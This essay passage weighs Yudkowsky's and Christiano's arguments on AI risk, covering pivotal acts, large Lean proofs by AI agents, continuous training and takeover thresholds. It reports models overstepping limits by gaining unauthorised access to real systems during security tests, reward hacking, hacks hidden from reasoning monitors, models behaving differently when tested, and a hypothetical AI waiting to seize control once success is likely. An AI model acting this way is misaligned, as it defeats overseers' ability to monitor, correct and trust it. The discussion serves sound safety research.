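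Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had written "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary". Another commenter doubted that the system could work at all, arguing that software able to recognise a rogue AI has to process a lot of information in complicated ways, so a clever enough AI could probably hack it.

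These objections weaken Critch's immune system example more than his distinction. He had asked readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that the example would be enough, much as Yudkowsky had offered burning GPUs as an act he did not endorse. But Critch's distinction doesn't answer the questions about enforcement, which would be just as hard for a hundred governments as for one laboratory.

Rob Bensinger, who shares most of Yudkowsky's view, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to stigmatising pivotal acts. He argued that even if there is only a one in ten chance that such an act turns out to be necessary, people would be better off if they had been able to discuss it openly beforehand. He added that a project that refuses to do anything drastic is safer in the sense that it is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but another project may still cause one. Every extra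 participant adds delay, and he expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones even without that delay.

Bensinger offered a much less destructive act than melting every GPU. Someone could use AGI to make accurate, fast-running emulations of human brains, then run thousands of copies of the best thinkers. The copies might be able to watch AI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. But this act is not weak in Yudkowsky's sense, since nobody knows how to emulate a human brain.

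A critic of the whole approach compared the problem to making a nuclear power station safe. A heroic team might prevent one meltdown, but most of the safety comes from many layers of protection that stop a failure from spreading. Bensinger thought AGI was too unlike anything before it for general lessons about complex systems to settle the question. He may be right, but his objection also applies to general lessons about the need for decisive action.

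### Two very large proofs

Christiano's claim about composition was a forecast when he made it in 2022. Two mathematics projects in 2026 came close to what he described. Both used Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The first concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected to need years to translate it into Lean. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of code, and the finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The only mathematical guidance humans gave was an occasional instruction to prioritise a topic.

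The early attempts failed. After some success, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after the researchers moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) helped to build. Prove2Me maps which theorem statements depend on which others. An agent can pick an unproved statement and work on it while other agents work on different ones. Lean checks each proof, and later agents can search for finished theorems and reuse them. In this case, the agents needed a good way of dividing up the work as well as skill at the small tasks.

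The second project was larger. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetries such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The original proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math recounts how its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) reported that the work consisted of 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

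Checking each piece also exposed a problem in a published argument for one important component of the human proof, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues took another route (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, 2026). According to Huxiu, the faulty step dated from 1986, and the repair involved a new theorem and help from two specialists, Lyons and Solomon.

Composition therefore works on a very large scale, at least in mathematics. Nobody could have practised either project a thousand times, and nobody will ever read all 43 million lines of code. Readers need only trust Lean and check that the final statement and its definitions mean what they should, which is far easier than producing the proof.

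However, Yudkowsky had already made an exception for mathematics in his story about the aliens and the ABC proof. Like the AI in that story, the Fermat agents were free to fail, because failed attempts only used up time and computing power. Someone trying to stop every dangerous AI project in the world would not have that freedom.

The agents also started from proofs that people had already found and divided into steps. *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant for the same task thinks we learn a great deal about formalisation from the result, but nothing about mathematics itself. This limitation may not matter much, because Anthropic also describes AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis that produced new mathematics. Anthropic adds that Claude seems to test its ideas with partial Lean proofs as it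 looks for new results.

Precise goals are harder to find outside mathematics. A program confirmed that the theorem the agents had proved matched the standard Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, but no standard statement exists for "melt all GPUs and do nothing else".

Neither proof is a pivotal act, because neither stops anyone from building a dangerous AI. The proofs support Christiano's account of how AIs can carry out very large projects, but they don't show whether such projects can make the world safe.

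Evidence from less tidy work points the same way, with a complication. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. They were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

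A 50% success rate is useful when someone can check the answer and try again, but it would be terrible for an action people can attempt only once. As horizons lengthen, an AI also does more work between human checks. Christiano's small tasks with quick feedback are getting bigger, so the safety people hoped to gain from frequent checking may shrink unless other AIs do the checking.

### Must one act end the danger?

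Suppose composition works, and AIs can do years of good alignment research in small, checkable pieces. Yudkowsky would reply that somebody else can still build an AI without using any of that research. Bensinger made this point to Christiano, arguing that even if people could align AIs exactly as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones, they would have to carry out a pivotal act at once, because attackers have the advantage.

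Christiano thought this treated the threat almost as magic. As destructive technologies spread, he expected people to build defences, governments to restrict access by law and treaty, and perhaps a strong world government to emerge eventually. He also objected to measuring the available time in calendar years. If AIs that represent human interests reasonably well do most of the thinking, a few years could contain as much deliberation and negotiation as people would otherwise manage in a century.

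Their disagreement depends partly on how suddenly one AI could pull ahead. If a single system can outgrow the rest of the world in days, even well-aligned competitors may be too late to respond, and the case for acting first becomes much stronger. If slightly weaker AIs are already widespread, they will have taken most of the easy opportunities before a new system arrives.

How powerful the AI must be also depends on politics. A commenter under Critch's earlier post described a trade-off in which a group with unlimited technical ability would need no political support, a ruler with unlimited political power would need no advanced technology, and any realistic plan needs some of each. Every agreement that governments reach and enforce lowers the power an AI would need to do the rest. In 2022, Yudkowsky thought the AI would need to be very powerful because he expected almost nothing from governments.

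They have since taken some steps. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had made a voluntary agreement with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Neither step obliges anyone to stop building more powerful systems, so the political route has made very little progress.

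## Reply to lethality 12: training can continue as intelligence rises

In lethality 12, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that moves from a safe level of intelligence to a dangerous one with only the alignment training it received at the safe level. Christiano replies, in the ninth disagreement of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, that developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. He sees "nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI" that would require one large transfer from a low level of intelligence to a high one.

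Continuing to train an AI as its intelligence rises is roughly like acclimatising on a mountain. A person flown from sea level to the top of Everest would pass out within minutes, but climbers who spend weeks moving up between camps can make the same ascent because their bodies adapt at each height. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky relies partly on a prediction that the nature of AI will change a lot, and calls that prediction "probably wrong" and "clearly overconfident".

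In his eighth disagreement, Christiano calls Yudkowsky's treatment of generalisation "generally pretty sloppy". He thinks many of the individual points are roughly right but too loosely stated to support a conclusion several steps later, though he doesn't assert the opposite conclusion. In his view, people mostly don't know yet how AI systems generalise and can learn a lot about it in advance.

The DeepMind survey has one comment on lethality 10 and one on lethality 12. In the first, a respondent asks why anyone would count on out-of-distribution generalisation instead of "optimizing for what we want on the dangerous distribution". But lethality 10 rules out training on lethal actions. Christiano's approach avoids this problem for a while, because developers can train on situations only slightly more dangerous than the last ones, where a failure causes financial losses rather than deaths.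 It stops working when the next slight increase in danger makes an irrecoverable failure possible.

The respondent mostly disagreed with lethality 12, saying that it "relies on the sharp left turn", a turn they thought unlikely. But lethality 12's two sentences don't imply a sharp turn, because a shift can be large without being sudden.

So far, the evidence favours Christiano on whether intelligence rises smoothly. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that AI progress had been fairly smooth. Shah had worked with the research group Epoch AI to combine benchmark scores since 2020 into one measure of capability, and progress on it still looked steady. He expects progress to be smooth relative to the computing power and labour used, even if AIs begin to speed up AI research, though it could be very fast in calendar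 time.

A smooth curve can still be steep. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year, and a developer that releases a model every six months would roughly triple the horizon with each release. Christiano expects little time between weak AI systems and very strong ones, and lists this as his tenth point of agreement with Yudkowsky.

### Learning before the critical try

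Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. In his first disagreement, he says this doesn't mean they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures, and he accuses Yudkowsky of often confusing the two claims. The charge is a little unfair to lethality 3, but it fits Yudkowsky's general pessimism about applying lessons from weaker systems.

Christiano thinks researchers can work on alignment much as they work on other technical problems. Even in 2022 they had small-scale models of alignment failures and standards for interpretability that they could try to meet. But while an aircraft maker whose planes crash has to fix them before anyone will buy more, a company can build valuable AI without solving alignment. He concludes that this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" and has a smaller effect on the scientific one.

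Two DeepMind respondents mostly agreed with lethality 3 but cited this disagreement in calling it misleading. Lethality 14, about problems that first appear in fully dangerous conditions, was among the items the team agreed with most. But one respondent called it "misleadingly true", because researchers can create analogous examples before the first critical try.

Christiano's sixteenth disagreement concerns deception, Yudkowsky's example in lethality 13 of a problem that might hide later ones. Christiano writes that people can study deception in advance, and that its power to hide other problems hardly changes the overall odds. His reason is that developers who fail to solve deception will die from that failure anyway, while those who solve it can see and study the later problems.

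The argument holds if a solution to deception keeps working as intelligence rises. A method that keeps one system honest might fail on a more intelligent one, and the developers might not notice, because a successful deceiver looks the same as an honest system. They would then have to solve deception again at each level of intelligence, without being sure whether they had succeeded.

Researchers can test inexpensively how reward hacking generalises. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that further training on examples of hacking that did only minor harm raised successful hacking on serious-harm tasks from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight raised hacking that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%.

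The effect was greater in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, as Yudkowsky would expect. But the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the models did not have to generalise far. The experiment also supports Christiano's first disagreement, because the researchers found a dangerous kind of carry-over without putting anyone at risk.

### Breeders and evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence that ability outruns alignment is human evolution. In his eighteenth disagreement, Christiano calls this a weak analogy, because developers can deliberately shape what an AI learns, and he suggests animal breeding as a better one. If humans had been bred to be friendly and corrigible (willing to accept correction), he thinks they would quite likely be so throughout the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he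 thinks it might break down only at a level "very far beyond current human abilities".

He expects it to break down somewhere, and he calls the conclusion tentative. Breeders can also only select on what they can see. A breeder who keeps only the dogs that never steal food in front of him will get some that never steal and some that wait until he leaves the room.

Christiano accepts something similar in his fifteenth point of agreement. He writes that once an AI is capable enough, a very wide range of motives would lead it to score well in training, because scoring well preserves its influence over the world. Continuous training would then fail to remove bad motives, however gradually intelligence rose. This is a more serious problem for his reply than anything in lethality 12.

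### The first moment when takeover is possible

In the discussion of his 2025 book, Yudkowsky replied that however small the steps are, one of them takes some AI from being unable to seize control to being able to. An AI's behaviour could also change abruptly even if its ability grows gradually. Suppose an AI wants control but will try to seize it only when it is more likely than not to succeed. It would behave well in every test up to a 45 per cent chance of success, then try to seize control at 55 per cent.

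Gradual growth also gives other AIs time to attempt a takeover too early. If many different systems are in use, one that is impatient or misjudges its odds might try with a 5 per cent chance of success, fail, and alert everybody. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore more convincing if dangerous AIs are patient and good at estimating their odds.

Small risks could add up over many stages. To take invented numbers, suppose developers pass through 100 stages after takeover becomes possible, and each stage has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a fatal fault that nobody detects. The chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent.

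Dividing the same path into 200 stages, each half as risky, leaves the total at 9.5 per cent. If halving each step cuts its risk to a quarter, the total falls to about 4.9 per cent. Christiano therefore needs each step's risk to fall faster than its size, which might happen if developers learn enough at each one. These totals also assume that the risks at different stages are independent. If one shared fault caused all the risk, so that an AI that was safe at the first stage would be safe at every other, the total over the original 100 stages would be only 0.1 per cent. Nobody has measured the risk per stage, how it changes with step size, or how far the stages share faults.

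### A fault that went out of sight

Yudkowsky also warns in lethality 12 that a problem may return after a first patch. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a related failure, in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during one training run.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google hid the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused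 the change.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. About 46 of the 126 were silent, compared with about 11 of the 100. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while open ones fell by only a tenth.

In this case the fault persisted throughout rather than returning after a patch, and the run did not involve a large increase in intelligence. But Christiano's reply assumes that developers can see what has gone wrong at one stage before they move to the next, and here the training made that harder. Google did catch the problem, and gives it as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Shah's median estimate in December 2025 was that monitoring such reasoning would remain useful for about four or five more years.

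### Tests that differ from reality

Other evidence concerns how models behave when they misunderstand their situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

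Finding the incidents was difficult. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents, but it had missed some transcripts with internet access. In August it found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

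A false belief about internet access doesn't explain every case. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled the internet when it tested Claude Mythos 5, and the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both alignment faults in system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. The faults therefore appeared before the incidents, as Christiano would expect, but noticing them early had not been enough to remove them.

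Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, sees signs that they are getting better at telling when they are being tested. As they do, good test results become weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Hubinger has some hope for interpretability, because a more capable model may be better at acting aligned during a test but not clearly better at hiding the pretence in its thoughts.

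### What present assurances rest on

Anthropic's case that its models are safe relies partly on the kind of continuity that Christiano describes. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that experience with earlier models makes severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment unlikely in the current ones. Anthropic also lists reasons why this reasoning might fail, including that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", which is close to what Yudkowsky warns about in lethality 12.

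In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's own report. If they are right, much of the present safety is passive in Yudkowsky's sense and shrinks as models improve.

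A gradual increase can also be hard to measure. In a second review, with much wider access to Anthropic's data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

None of this evidence tests the shift to an AI intelligent enough to overpower people. Some of these models outperform mathematicians on hard problems, but people could still examine every failure afterwards and change something. In Yudkowsky's two-barrel analogy, all the draws so far come from barrel A. A direct test would need an AI that could take control if it tried, and a bad result would be the AI taking control.

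### Positions on the remaining risk

Hubinger describes how lethality 12 could be right even if training is continuous. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He thinks the faults people have seen so far are the easy versions, because misaligned models tend to write out their bad reasoning and people can still check their work directly.

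Hubinger says a model can adopt various personas. One might be a misaligned AI from science fiction, and another might follow the model's guess about how a real superintelligence would behave. A weak model plays the superintelligence badly, so training selects against that persona. As the model becomes more capable, the same training starts to favour the superintelligent persona, which may be aligned or misaligned. A misaligned one would be much better at hiding its misalignment. This could happen without skipping any stage of training, and it would be an example of the "new internal choices and modes" in lethality 12.

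He worries most about long training on tasks such as running a business, which reward an AI for gathering resources and influence. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of causing a catastrophic problem, and in 2025 he thought developers had barely encountered it yet. But evidence has led him to lower his estimate of the chance that the initial training on text alone produces misalignment, from 5–10% to 1–5%.

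Shah is more optimistic. He finds catastrophic misalignment plausible but knows of no argument strong enough to make him expect it by default. In late 2025, he said that developers were training models by trial and error on tasks lasting at most a week, so he expected the models to learn to pursue short-term rewards, not long-term goals. He sees some risk that good behaviour will fail to generalise once AIs can take over, but thinks people can already work on the underlying problems, such as how to oversee AIs more capable than humans.

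Shah also distinguishes ability from behaviour, which partly supports Yudkowsky. He considers an unexpected jump in ability unlikely, but he thinks a model's tendency to do harm could change significantly from one version to the next, because small changes late in training can have large effects. A developer therefore can't assume that the next model will behave well because the last one did, even if the new model is only slightly more capable.

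Christiano's reply to lethality 12 is consistent with his doubts about training, because training can continue at every level of intelligence and still reward the wrong thing. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he doubts that developers could build any reward into training that would be safe for an arbitrarily smart AI to pursue as hard as possible. He has most hope for rewards that get smarter in parallel with the AI.
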